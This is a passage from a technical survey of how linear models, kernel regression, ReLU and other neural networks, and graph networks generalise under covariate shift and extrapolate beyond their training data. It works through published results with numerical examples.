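Shifting the whole test distribution one unit along an axis has the same effect, because $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ averages $xx^{\top}$ without subtracting the mean. Both shifts move the distribution a Wasserstein distance of 1, but one adds a hundred times as much risk as the other. In general, a shift by a vector $v$ adds $(\sigma^2/n)\,v^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}v$ to the risk.

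The target here is linear along both axes, so a linear target alone doesn't make a direction safe. A linear target does ensure that the error grows no faster than the square of the distance and shrinks with more data. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 reduces the risk after the worse shift from 1.02 to about 0.01.

No method that uses only the training data can do much better than least squares. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) proves this more generally for maximum likelihood, which is the same as least squares when the noise is Gaussian. The result covers a broad class of models that includes logistic regression. Its formula for the error rate replaces the two covariance matrices with Fisher information matrices, which measure how strongly data constrain each parameter. Maximum likelihood achieves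 this rate up to a logarithmic factor, and no method that uses only the training data can beat the rate by more than a constant factor. Importance weighting is less efficient here, even when the density ratio is known.

The theorem requires a well-specified model, one that can represent the true rule exactly. If the true rule is curved and the model is a straight line, the line that fits best on the training inputs isn't the one that fits best on the test inputs, and weighting can help again. Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. That seems right, but the theorem also requires the training data to determine every parameter, which they usually don't in large networks.

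### Directions the training data never varied

If the training variance along the second axis is zero, $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ has no inverse, and every value of the second weight fits the data equally well. For a linear model, the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If those inputs all have a zero in the second position, the gradient does too, so gradient descent leaves the second weight at its initial value. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) uses this case to introduce its analysis of networks.

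Training that starts from zero weights therefore ends at the minimum-norm solution, the best fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This solution gives zero weight to every direction in which the training data never varied. If the true weight $w_2$ is also zero, test inputs can move any distance along the second axis without adding error. Otherwise, movement along this axis increases the error by $w_2^2$ times the average squared test input along it. For $w_2=3$ and an average of 1, the increase is 9, regardless of the number of training examples.

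A little variation along a direction makes its weight learnable in principle, but He and colleagues show that the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the variance. In the two-axis example, estimating the first weight to within about 0.1 takes 100 examples, and estimating the second takes 10,000. The time gradient descent needs is also inversely proportional to the variance, so stopping a run early leaves the weight on a low-variance direction near its starting value.

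Networks with more layers have the same problem, and they normally start from random weights instead of zeros. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when all the data lie in a flat subspace, training without regularisation does not change the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to that subspace. The trained network's response to perpendicular movements therefore depends partly on its random starting weights. He et al. find a similar dependence in deeper ReLU networks. When they added slight variation in the unused directions, ReLU networks needed much more data than linear ones to suppress the response.

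Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, pulls this leftover response towards zero. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) tested it on networks with several layers but no nonlinearity. Deeper networks had clearly smaller errors off the data subspace, although all depths fitted the training task about equally well. Stronger decay reduced the off-subspace error faster but made the fit worse. Like the minimum-norm solution, weight decay helps only if the correct answer doesn't depend on the unused directions.

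### More parameters than data

When a linear model has more inputs than training examples, some directions are always missing from the data, because $n$ examples span at most $n$ dimensions. The minimum-norm solution then usually fits every training answer exactly, including its noise. Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2020 that fitting the noise sometimes does little harm, which is called benign overfitting. It requires a few directions with high variance and a very large number with low variance. The solution fits the noise using tiny weights on the many low-variance directions, and an ordinary test input's components along those directions are too small for the weights to matter.

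A shift can enlarge the test inputs in just those directions. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, multiply the test variance by $\alpha$ in the $k$ high-variance directions and by $\beta$ in all the others. Up to constant factors, the part of the excess risk that comes from noise is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\alpha\,\frac{k}{n}+\beta\,\frac{n}{R_k}\right).$$

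Here $R_k$ is the effective number of low-variance directions, which equals their actual number when they all have the same variance. Without a shift, $\alpha=\beta=1$. Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if it lowers the excess risk and malignant if it raises it.

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both below 1, the shift is beneficial, and if both are above 1, it is malignant. If one is above 1 and the other is below, the outcome depends on $R_k$. In one simulation, with $n=60$ and $k=10$, the shift doubled the variance in the main directions and cut it to a tenth in the rest. For $\sigma^2=1$, the formula gives the following values.

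| Low-variance directions | Noise error without the shift | Noise error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 6,000 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

With 200 low-variance directions, each carries a noticeable share of the noise, so shrinking them helps more than doubling the main directions hurts. With 6,000, the noise is spread so thinly that only the main directions matter. The crossover is at about 320 directions according to the formula, whose constants are approximate, and the simulation also showed a crossover. The opposite shift, with $\alpha$ below one and $\beta$ above one, changed from malignant to beneficial as the number of inputs grew.

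A beneficial shift may reduce the squared error without reducing it relative to the size of the correct answers. For example, if every test input shrinks towards zero, the correct answers shrink too, and so does the squared error of any linear model without an intercept.

The tests on photographs avoid this problem because they measure classification accuracy. Mallinar and colleagues fitted minimum-norm linear classifiers to a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images. Accuracy rose on blurred images, which have less variance, and fell on images with pixel noise, which adds variance in the low-variance directions. Combining blur and noise helped a severely overparameterised classifier, for which the low-variance directions hardly matter, but hurt a mildly overparameterised one. This is what the formula predicts, even though the labels don't come from a linear rule.

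Mallinar and colleagues tested the prediction on three-layer ReLU networks trained until they almost exactly fitted noisy answers from a linear rule. When there were more input dimensions than training examples, the beneficial shifts lowered the error and the malignant ones raised it. When there were fewer, both kinds raised the error, the malignant ones more so. Changing the network's width didn't alter this. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 also did worse on both blurred and noisy images. Most networks in practice have more training examples than input dimensions, however many weights they have, so the theory seems better at ranking shifts for them than at predicting which ones will help.

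*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) allows any test covariance. It calls the high-variance directions of the training data major and the rest minor. Along the major directions, the risk follows the trace formula. Along the minor directions, the risk depends on the overall size of the test variance but not on how the shift distributes that variance among them.

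The first simulation had ten major directions and $n^2$ minor ones. The shifts multiplied the risk terms for one group or the other by 5, 25 or 100. Larger shifts gave larger errors, but in every case the excess risk fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

A second simulation used a much larger shift in the minor directions. The training variance was 1 in ten major directions and $1/\sqrt n$ in about $\sqrt n$ minor ones, while the test variance was 1 in every direction. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the squared training error, now performed badly. With $\lambda=\sqrt n$, each minor weight contributes noise of about $\sigma^2/(4\sqrt n)$, so the $\sqrt n$ minor weights together contribute about $\sigma^2/4$, however large $n$ is. A stronger penalty reduces this noise but also shrinks the major weights, which should be large. The best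 balance is at $\lambda=n^{0.75}$, where the errors from noise and shrinkage are both of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Principal component regression did much better. It fits weights only for the directions in which the training inputs vary most and sets the other weights to zero. Its excess risk fell as $n^{-0.99}$, compared with $n^{-0.48}$ for ridge regression with the best penalty. Ten times as much data reduced the risk by a factor of almost ten with principal component regression, but only three with ridge.

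This advantage depends on the true weights being zero in the minor directions, as they were in the simulation. In the two-axis example with one unit of test variance added along the second axis, fitting the second weight adds an expected 1.01 to the risk, and setting it to zero adds $1.01\,w_2^2$. Dropping the direction is therefore better if $w_2$ is between −1 and 1, and worse outside that range.

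High training variance doesn't guarantee a small error either. In *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, Li and Sonthalia (2025) calculate the risk of minimum-norm solutions when one direction has more variance than any other. Suppose there are ten times as many input dimensions as examples, this direction has eleven times the variance of each other one, and the labels contain no noise. Their formula gives an excess risk of about 2.5 if the target depends only on the high-variance direction and 0.9 if it depends only on the rest. The minimum-norm solution recovers only about half of the weight along the high-variance direction, and the large inputs there amplify the shortfall. But the target also varies eleven times as much in the first case, so the errors are about 22% and 90% of the target's variance. In relative terms, the high-variance direction is still much easier to learn.

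The size of a change to the training covariance can also be a misleading guide to its effect on error. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) takes training data that allow benign overfitting and adds a few directions with variance as high as a million. The noise part of the error changes in proportion to the number of directions added, regardless of their variance.

### Easy and hard shifts

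The main directions of the test data needn't line up with those of the training data. To compare them, Tripuraneni and colleagues measure the test variance along each main direction of the training data. Let $v_i$ be the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$, the perpendicular directions along which the training inputs vary without correlation, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along each. The overlap coefficients are

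$$r_i=v_i^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}\,v_i,$$

and the trace in the excess risk becomes the sum of the ratios $r_i/\lambda_i$. Without a shift, every ratio is 1.

A shift is easy, in their terminology, if these ratios never fall as $\lambda_i$ rises and the total test variance is no larger than the total training variance. It is hard if the ratios never rise and the total test variance is no smaller. Easy shifts concentrate the test data in directions that varied a lot in training, while hard shifts concentrate it in directions that varied little. In the two-axis example, the total variance is 1.01. Splitting the same total into test variances of 1.005 and 0.005 lowers the risk from 0.02 to 0.015, while splitting it into 0.51 and 0.50 raises the risk to 0.505.

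Training data can also vary more than the test data in every direction, which lowers all the ratios. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) describes such a "free-lunch" shift for models pre-trained on one dataset and adapted to another. If the pre-training inputs have $\alpha$ times the variance of the target inputs in every direction, the added noise error falls by a factor of $\alpha$ and the bias stays the same.

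Tripuraneni and colleagues extend the ordering to random feature models. These are networks with one hidden layer in which the first-layer weights keep their random starting values and training fits only the output weights. They let the numbers of inputs, examples and hidden units grow together. If the training and test data have the same total variance and the label noise isn't too large, harder shifts give larger errors whatever the activation function.

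This ordering leaves many pairs of shifts unranked. For example, a shift might add test variance along the directions with the most and least training variance and remove it from those in between. Tripuraneni and colleagues construct shifts that the ordering can't compare, and show that the number of hidden units or the activation function can change which of them causes the larger error.

Their theory also explains how ID and OOD error change together as a model grows. When a random feature model has no ridge penalty and more hidden units than training examples, only one term of its error depends on the number of hidden units, and a shift multiplies that term by a constant. As hidden units are added, the OOD error is therefore an exact straight-line function of the ID error, with that constant as the slope. The slope is at least one for hard shifts and at most one for easy ones, again assuming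 equal total variance. If the slope is 1.5, a larger model that lowers the ID error by 0.10 lowers the OOD error by 0.15. For hard shifts, the gap between the two errors therefore narrows as the model grows.

The accuracies of real image classifiers follow similar straight lines. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on greyscale images, where the slope is above one, and on images whose labels human annotators agreed on, where it is below one. The match with the theory is only qualitative, since these classifiers learn their features and differ from one another in more than size. The theory also can't cover nonlinear targets, because in the limit it uses, a random feature model can learn only their linear part.

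Whether a ridge penalty should change with the shift depends on assumptions about the true weights. Tripuraneni and colleagues draw these weights at random with no preferred direction, and find that with infinitely many hidden units and equal total variance, the best penalty is the same for every shift. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, let the weights align with particular directions of the data. Then, even with fewer parameters than examples, the best penalty can be negative, which enlarges the weights instead of shrinking them. A penalty that works best on held-out training data may therefore be wrong for the shifted data.

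### Kernel regression

Kernel regression, which describes very wide networks when the kernel is the NTK, extends this analysis to nonlinear functions. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, break the target into functions $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ that play the role of the directions $v_i$. These are the kernel's eigenfunctions under the training distribution, and each has an eigenvalue $\eta_i$. On average, a model trained on $n$ examples recovers the fraction

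$$\frac{n\eta_i}{n\eta_i+\kappa}$$

of the target's component along $\phi_i$, where $\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the kernel, the penalty and $n$. With $n=100$ and $\kappa=1$, the model recovers 91% of a component with eigenvalue 0.1 and 9% of one with eigenvalue 0.001.

The effect of a shift depends on the overlap matrix

$$O_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_i(x)\,\phi_j(x)].$$

This matrix is the identity under the training distribution. For a linear kernel, its diagonal contains the ratios $r_i/\lambda_i$. A shift tends to raise the error if it moves test inputs to places where the poorly learned eigenfunctions are large, and to lower it if those functions are small there.

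Canatar and colleagues used their formula to search for helpful and harmful shifts. They trained on a uniform distribution over 1,000 handwritten eights and nines, and gave each image an adjustable probability of appearing in the test. The predicted error is a differentiable function of these probabilities, so they used gradient descent to find a test distribution with low error and gradient ascent to find one with high error. Images that were likely in one were unlikely in the other. When they trained networks with three hidden layers of 2,000 units, the measured errors closely followed the predictions. Error was lower on the helpful distribution than on the unshifted one, and higher on the harmful one.

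All three distributions use the same 1,000 images, so neither shift leaves the training support. The experiment is good evidence that the theory describes wide networks on real images, but it doesn't test extrapolation. When a direction is missing from the training data, the formula gives the same answer as before. In a linear example with 120 inputs, Canatar and colleagues used a target that depended on 60 of them, but mostly on 40 of those 60. Training data that varied only along those 40 inputs left an error that no amount of data removed. With fewer than 60 examples, however, this narrower data gave a smaller total error than data that varied along all 60 inputs, because the model needed fewer examples to learn the most important weights.

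The same method can adjust the training distribution for a fixed test distribution. With 30 training examples, the best distribution favoured digits close to their class average, but it did worse than other choices when there were more examples. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) cautions that such gains may arise because the learning method is poor. It also proves that the benefit can be real, because some classes of functions of binary inputs are learnable from a different training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same.

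Canatar and colleagues derive their formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, though simulations support the result. The formula is hard to apply to ordinary deep networks mainly because it assumes a fixed kernel. Even for finite-width networks with frozen random features, *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) shows that the corrections to the test error depend on how the kernel fluctuates jointly between training and test inputs, so they can't be determined from measurements on the training inputs alone. When the features change during training, the eigenfunctions and their eigenvalues change too. A direction with little variance in the pixels may then vary a lot in the features, or disappear from them. We can still apply the excess-risk formula to a trained network's last layer, using the network's features as the inputs,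 if the target is close to linear in those features. But the formula can't predict which features the network will learn, or how they will respond to inputs from outside the training support.

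## How ReLU networks continue a function past the data

Along any straight path away from the training data, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes a straight line, even if the true function curves. How soon this happens and whether the line has the right slope depend on training.

### Why the output becomes linear

An input moving away from the origin along a ray can be written as $x=tv$, where $v$ is a direction of length one and $t$ is the distance. A unit in the first hidden layer with bias $b$ computes $w\cdot x+b$, which along the ray equals $t\,(w\cdot v)+b$. This is a straight line in $t$, so each unit switches on or off at most once. Past the last of these switches, every first-layer unit outputs either zero or a linear function of $t$. The second layer therefore receives only linear functions of $t$, and each of its units can switch at most once after that. The same argument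 applies to every later layer, so beyond some distance the network's output is linear in $t$.

This doesn't determine how far out a unit switches. A unit with $w\cdot v=0.01$ and $b=-1$ switches at $t=100$, which may be far beyond the data. As Xu and colleagues point out, the finite number of linear pieces determines the error only in the limit, so we can't use it to predict what a network does just past the edge of the training data.

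Their first theorem does. It covers two-layer ReLU networks, which have one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the NTK regime (the idealised conditions under which the neural tangent kernel stays fixed). For every direction $v$ there is a final slope $\beta_v$, and for any step $h>0$,

$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right| = O\!\left(\frac1t\right).$$

If the input is ten times further out, the bound on the remaining change in slope is ten times smaller.

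The proof treats the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the full input is $(tv,1)$. A unit is on if its weight vector has a positive dot product with this input. Dividing the input by $t$ doesn't change the sign, so we can use $(v,1/t)$ instead, which approaches $(v,0)$ as $t$ grows. The angle between these two vectors is $\arctan(1/t)$. Since the weight vectors in the NTK regime point in random directions, the fraction of units that will still switch as $t$ grows is $\arctan(1/t)/\pi$. That is 25% at $t=1$, 3.2% at $t=10$ and 0.3% at $t=100$. The slope changes only when units switch, and the rest of the proof shows that the remaining switches can change it only by order $1/t$.

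The final slope along a straight path depends on its direction $v$ and not on its starting point $x_0$, because $(x_0+tv,1)/t$ approaches $(v,0)$ as $t$ grows.

Wu and colleagues state a version of this result for networks with any number of layers, in which the output is exactly linear along each ray. But their kernel describes networks without biases. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so it is linear along rays from the origin even within the range of the training data. For deep networks with biases, the evidence that linearity sets in early comes from experiments.

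Xu and colleagues trained two-layer and four-layer networks on simple nonlinear functions, using more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each trained network they chose 5,000 random directions, started where each one leaves the training support, and recorded about 100 predictions at equal steps, out to ten times the training range. They fitted a straight line to the predictions. The $R^2$ of the fit, which is 1 for a perfect line, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. This threshold is strict enough to be informative, because correctly continuing a parabola over such a range would have given an $R^2$ of about 0.955, and a square root about 0.98.

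### Which targets ReLU networks extrapolate

A network that continues in straight lines can match only targets that are close to linear along rays from the origin. Xu and colleagues tested this with training inputs between −1 and 1 (or −0.5 and 0.5) in each coordinate and test inputs reaching as far as 10. The networks did well on linear functions across many choices of depth, width and learning rate, but failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots.

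On a curved target, the error grows gradually as inputs move away from the training data. A network that learns $x^2$ on the interval from −3 to 3 has a slope of about 6 at the right-hand edge, so it continues roughly along $6x-9$, as Rocha and colleagues describe. This line gives 12 instead of 12.25 at $x=3.5$, 27 instead of 36 at $x=6$, and 171 instead of 900 at $x=30$.

The L1 norm, $|x_1|+\dots+|x_d|$, is an intermediate case. It grows at a constant rate along any ray from the origin, but it is nonlinear because it has a kink wherever a coordinate changes sign. In the direction $(0.6,-0.8)$, for example, it grows by 1.4 per unit of distance. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated it correctly with suitable training settings and failed with others, even with only one input variable. A ReLU network can represent $|x|$ exactly with two hidden units, so the failures come from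 the solution that training reaches.

### What the training data must cover

A linear target alone doesn't make a direction safe for a ReLU network, even with unlimited noise-free data. Suppose the target is $3x$, with a single input, and take a two-layer network without biases. All its hidden units together amount to

$$f(x)=a\max(0,x)+b\max(0,-x),$$

which has one slope for positive inputs and a separate one for negative inputs. Training on positive inputs sets $a=3$ and never affects $b$. If $b$ starts at zero, the network predicts 0 at $x=-5$, where the true value is −15. Least squares on the same data would have recovered the whole line from a single example, because a linear model has only one slope to learn.

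One example on each side of zero would also have been enough for the network. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that with $d$ input dimensions, a two-layer network in the NTK regime learns a linear target exactly and everywhere if the training set contains $d$ mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites ($2d$ examples in all).

We can see why from the kernel. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points. Opposite points have opposite answers under a linear target, so their similarities enter the sum with opposite signs. For this kernel,

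$$K(x,x_i)-K(x,-x_i)\;\propto\;x\cdot x_i,$$

so the kinks cancel and the prediction is linear. A linear function that is right on $d$ perpendicular vectors is right everywhere. Xu and colleagues checked the result by computing the kernel predictions for 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind. The test error was zero up to rounding.

Real training sets don't come in such pairs, so the second theorem instead requires the support of the training distribution to contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube or sphere centred on the origin. As the number of examples grows, the network then converges to the linear target at every point, however far away. The network therefore needs data on both sides of the origin in every direction, while linear regression needs only enough variation to determine $d$ slopes.

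To test the condition, Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear functions of up to 32 inputs, with 10,000 examples. In some runs the training cube covered all directions. In others they fixed the first input at 0.1, or kept some or all of the inputs positive or negative. The test data covered all directions and reached up to ten times further out. Errors were small when the training data covered every direction and much larger otherwise.

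Some of these restrictions are more serious than others. If an input never varies, no method can learn its slope from the data, as with the unused directions in linear regression. If an input varies but stays positive, the data do determine the linear function, and the network fails because it can also represent functions that bend at the origin. Subtracting the training mean from each input can't help in the first case, but it may help in the second by putting data on both sides of the origin. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this, because the shift adds a constant to the target.

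The theorem also requires the whole target to be linear, so it gives no guarantee for the earlier toy function, $3x_1+x_2^2$, even along $x_1$, where the function rises at a constant rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations do harm by leaving some directions out of the training data. For example, if every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, the data lack some combinations of features.

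### Confidence far from the data

A classifier computes one score per class and usually converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. With two classes, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the gap between the scores. In a ReLU network, each score eventually becomes linear along a ray, so the gap does too. Suppose the gap is 1 at the edge of the data, giving a confidence of 73%, and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. Twenty units further out, the gap is 11 and the confidence is 99.998%.

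*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU classifiers become highly confident far from the data in almost every direction. The exceptions are directions in which the highest class scores rise at the same rate. Because this result follows from the architecture, no training method can prevent it at arbitrarily large distances.

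High confidence far from the training data isn't always wrong. If the class depends only on the angle of the input, as in Hanneke and Kpotufe's example of the two spheres, a classifier that is correct near the origin can stay correct along the whole ray. But its confidence would be just as high if the class changed along the way, so confidence can't be used to detect the change.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot move indefinitely far along a ray. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence on images therefore cannot grow arbitrarily high. The fixed range also allows a remedy from Hein and colleagues, who add inputs from outside the data to training, search near each one for the point where the classifier is most confident, and penalise confidence there. This greatly reduced confidence far from the data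 and left the test error about the same. Normalisation layers can also limit the growth of the scores by keeping activations bounded.

### Other activation functions

How a network extrapolates depends on its activation function. Xu and colleagues trained networks with tanh, cosine and quadratic activations, which extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target function. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target if the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate the other targets well. Cosine networks were hard to train when they had more than a couple of inputs.

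An activation function that resembles the target helps extrapolation only if the resemblance remains after the layers are composed. A two-layer network with quadratic activations extrapolated quadratic targets well, but a four-layer one didn't. The four-layer network applies the square three times in succession, so it is a polynomial of degree eight. The higher powers can nearly cancel within the range of the training data, but they dominate outside it.

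A GELU network can grow on both sides of its training data, even though each of its units flattens on one side. GELU, an activation common in transformers, computes $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is nearly $z$ for large positive $z$ and nearly zero for large negative $z$. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and it grew on both sides of that range. The 34 units with positive input weights were active on the right, and the 30 with negative input weights were active on the left. The network's final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At $x=200$ it returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

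In repeat measurements on 15 GELU networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 networks had both positive and negative input weights, and their outputs grew on both sides. The other network had only positive input weights, and its output flattened on the left. So GELU networks usually behave like ReLU networks in this respect. Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than a ReLU or sigmoid network did.

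A network can also continue along a curve if it multiplies activations. Polynomial networks do this with the Hadamard product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Far along a ray, each factor is linear in the distance, so a product of $N$ factors is a polynomial of degree at most $N$. Wu and colleagues prove that infinitely wide polynomial networks continue as polynomials of this form. In their experiments, a polynomial network nearly followed $x^3+x^2-10x+5$ past the training data, while an ordinary network continued in a straight line.

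Even with the extra flexibility, a network still needs data in every direction. A product network extrapolated $x_1^2+x_2^2$ correctly when its training data surrounded the origin, but failed when both training inputs were always positive. Wu and colleagues also state a theorem that $d$ perpendicular unit vectors and their opposites are enough for a degree-two network to learn any quadratic function exactly, but $x_1x_2$ is a counterexample. It is zero at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$, so the minimum-norm fit to those four points is zero everywhere.

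One of their image tests moves inputs along rays from the origin. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing with pixel values divided by ten, then tested them on progressively brighter images, up to full brightness. Networks with and without products did about equally well at the training brightness, but those with products did better on brighter images. In a second test, networks had to add two handwritten digits, with ten of the hundred digit pairs held out from training. Products raised the accuracy of convolutional networks on the held-out pairs from 62% to 83%. This is weaker evidence about continuation, because many of the held-out pairs' sums also occur among the training pairs.

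*Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists many recent architectures that use elementwise (Hadamard) products, including language models such as Mamba and xLSTM. A common form is the gated linear unit, which multiplies one linear function of its input by an activation of another. If the activation levels off, the product grows linearly, and if it is a ReLU, the product can grow quadratically. Results about plain ReLU networks therefore don't automatically carry over to gated models.

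### Graph networks and the nonlinear step

Many useful functions are neither linear nor polynomial, but we can compute them by alternating simple nonlinear operations with linear ones. If the architecture performs the nonlinear operations, the trained parts only need to learn linear functions, which ReLU networks can extrapolate. Xu and colleagues call this linear algorithmic alignment and use it to explain why graph neural networks sometimes work on much larger graphs than they were trained on.

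A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and each edge can have a weight, such as the length of a road. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers at each node. In every round, a small feedforward network processes each neighbour's numbers together with the edge weight, and the node combines the results, usually by adding them. Every node uses the same small network, so the model can run on a graph of any size.

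The standard worked case is finding shortest paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm starts with distance 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else, and then repeats the update

$$d_k(u)=\min_{v}\big[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big],$$

where $v$ runs over the neighbours of $u$ (and $u$ itself, at no cost) and $w(v,u)$ is the weight of the edge. If one neighbour is at distance 4 along an edge of weight 5, and another is at distance 7 along an edge of weight 1, the new distance is $\min(9,8)=8$. After $k$ rounds, each node has the length of the shortest path from the source that uses at most $k$ edges.

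If the graph network combines the results from each node's neighbours by taking their minimum instead of their sum, its small network only has to learn $d+w$, which is linear. With a sum, the small networks would have to reproduce the minimum, which they can approximate only within the range of the training data.

Xu and colleagues trained both versions on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge weights between 1 and 5, then tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with weights up to 10 and a wider variety of structures. The two versions performed similarly inside the training distribution, but only the version with the minimum extrapolated well.

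The training graphs mattered too. Errors were high when the training graphs had very few edges or very many, and lower in between, perhaps because extreme graphs allow shortcuts that fail elsewhere. But in a simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has, networks trained on trees extrapolated well, even though trees have very few edges. For a one-layer version of this task, Xu and colleagues prove that a network that takes a maximum learns the right answer if the training graphs are varied enough. Each graph is represented by a vector of four numbers: its highest and lowest neighbour counts, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. The training graphs are varied enough if these vectors span all four dimensions. Cycles violate this condition, because every node in a cycle has exactly two neighbours, and networks trained on cycles extrapolated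 poorly. Complete graphs, in which every node is joined to every other, also violate it, but networks trained on them extrapolated well, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Putting the nonlinear step into the inputs can also work. In a third task, a network predicted the velocities of stars that attract one another. The force depends on the inverse square of the distance, which a ReLU network can't continue past its training data. Xu and colleagues gave each pair of stars an extra input, $m_v(x_v-x_u)/\|x_v-x_u\|^3$, where $m_v$ is the mass of the attracting star and $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the positions. This adds no information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but it makes the remaining computation linear. The error fell for stars closer together than any in training, and for stars twice as heavy.

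Both approaches require a person to know the nonlinear operation. The general hypothesis is only that some training set exists from which the network learns the right function, and Xu and colleagues prove it only for the neighbour-count task.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove much more about shortest paths. Their networks take minimums and can have any width and depth, so the result doesn't rely on the NTK regime. The training set contains a small number of specially chosen graphs, nearly all simple chains, and the loss includes a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. The proof shows that no network can fit these graphs accurately with fewer nonzero weights than Bellman–Ford needs. A network with almost the lowest possible loss must then have that minimal structure, and the chains determine its few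 nonzero weights almost exactly.

If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum and the training graphs have $M$ nodes reachable from their sources, then on any graph, whatever its size, every output is within a factor of $1\pm M\epsilon$ of what Bellman–Ford would give. With $M=200$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, the error is at most 2%. The guarantee covers a fixed number of Bellman–Ford rounds, so in a large graph it applies to true shortest distances only for nodes whose shortest path has at most that many edges.

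Gradient descent can't directly minimise a loss that counts nonzero weights, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values. Gradient descent then found networks that extrapolated as the theory predicts.

### Whether the match must be exact

These results test the claim by Rocha and colleagues that only a representation with the same structure as the data-generating process generalises beyond the training distribution. In their definition, a representation has the same structure if its parts and operations correspond to those of the process and preserve its relations on every admissible input. An approximation calibrated on a region doesn't meet this definition, however accurate it is there.

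They divide the requirement into two conditions. The architecture must be able to represent the true function (representability), and the training data must determine which representable function it is (observability). For ReLU networks, they take observability to mean that every kink in the target lies inside the training region. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth won't produce the other 47, even if it can represent all fifty. They cite $|x|$ as a target that meets both conditions and that a ReLU network extrapolates with almost no error.

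This account fits the successes on linear targets and shortest paths, and the failures on curved targets. But meeting the two conditions isn't enough, because the inductive bias also has to favour the right continuation over others that fit the data equally well. Xu and colleagues found that networks trained in some settings fail on $|x|$ even when the kink lies inside the data. Networks also failed on linear targets, which have no kinks, when the training inputs were all positive.

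An exact match probably isn't necessary either. Nerem and colleagues' bound applies to networks that only approximate Bellman–Ford, and their relative error doesn't grow with the size of the graph. Similarly, a network that learns $3x$ with a slope of 3.01 is off by a third of a percent at every distance. In both cases, the class of functions the network can represent contains the true rule, but the trained network only approximates it.

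Rocha and colleagues anticipate objections based on high accuracy and reply that their criterion "concerns what is computed, not what is scored", and that only exact agreement under an adversarially chosen shift would count against it. This standard is so strict that it makes their claim nearly true by definition, since only an exact model can be exact everywhere. A weaker claim seems right, namely that a network must continue in the same form as the target to keep the relative error small at every distance. Over short distances, the error can stay small without a matching form, as the straight-line continuation of $x^2$ showed at $x=3.5$.

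The more useful part of their account is a rule for models that mix trained and fixed components. An output inherits the limits of every trained component used to compute it, and of no others. In the shortest-path network, the minimum is fixed and the addition is trained, so errors can come only from the addition, though they can build up over many rounds. If the trained part returns 1.01 times the correct sum each time, a path of 20 equal edges comes out about 11% too long.

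We can also use the rule to predict which directions of shift are safe. Suppose a model computes an input's distance from a centre point and passes only that distance, not the angle, to a ReLU network. If the target doesn't depend on the angle either, rotating an input around the centre adds no error, however far it moves from the training data. Moving it outwards changes the distance, and the network's output then continues in a straight line.

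## Networks that level off or fall back to a default answer

Far from the training data, the output of a plain ReLU network continues in a straight line. Many networks in use, including transformers, have layers that rescale their activations to a fixed size, so their output levels off instead. When networks with thousands of inputs are given unfamiliar images or text, their outputs often drift towards a constant close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. Whether either behaviour is safer than linear growth depends on the true function.

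### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation takes the activations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of one layer on one input, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$\tilde z_j=\frac{z_j-\mu}{s}.$$

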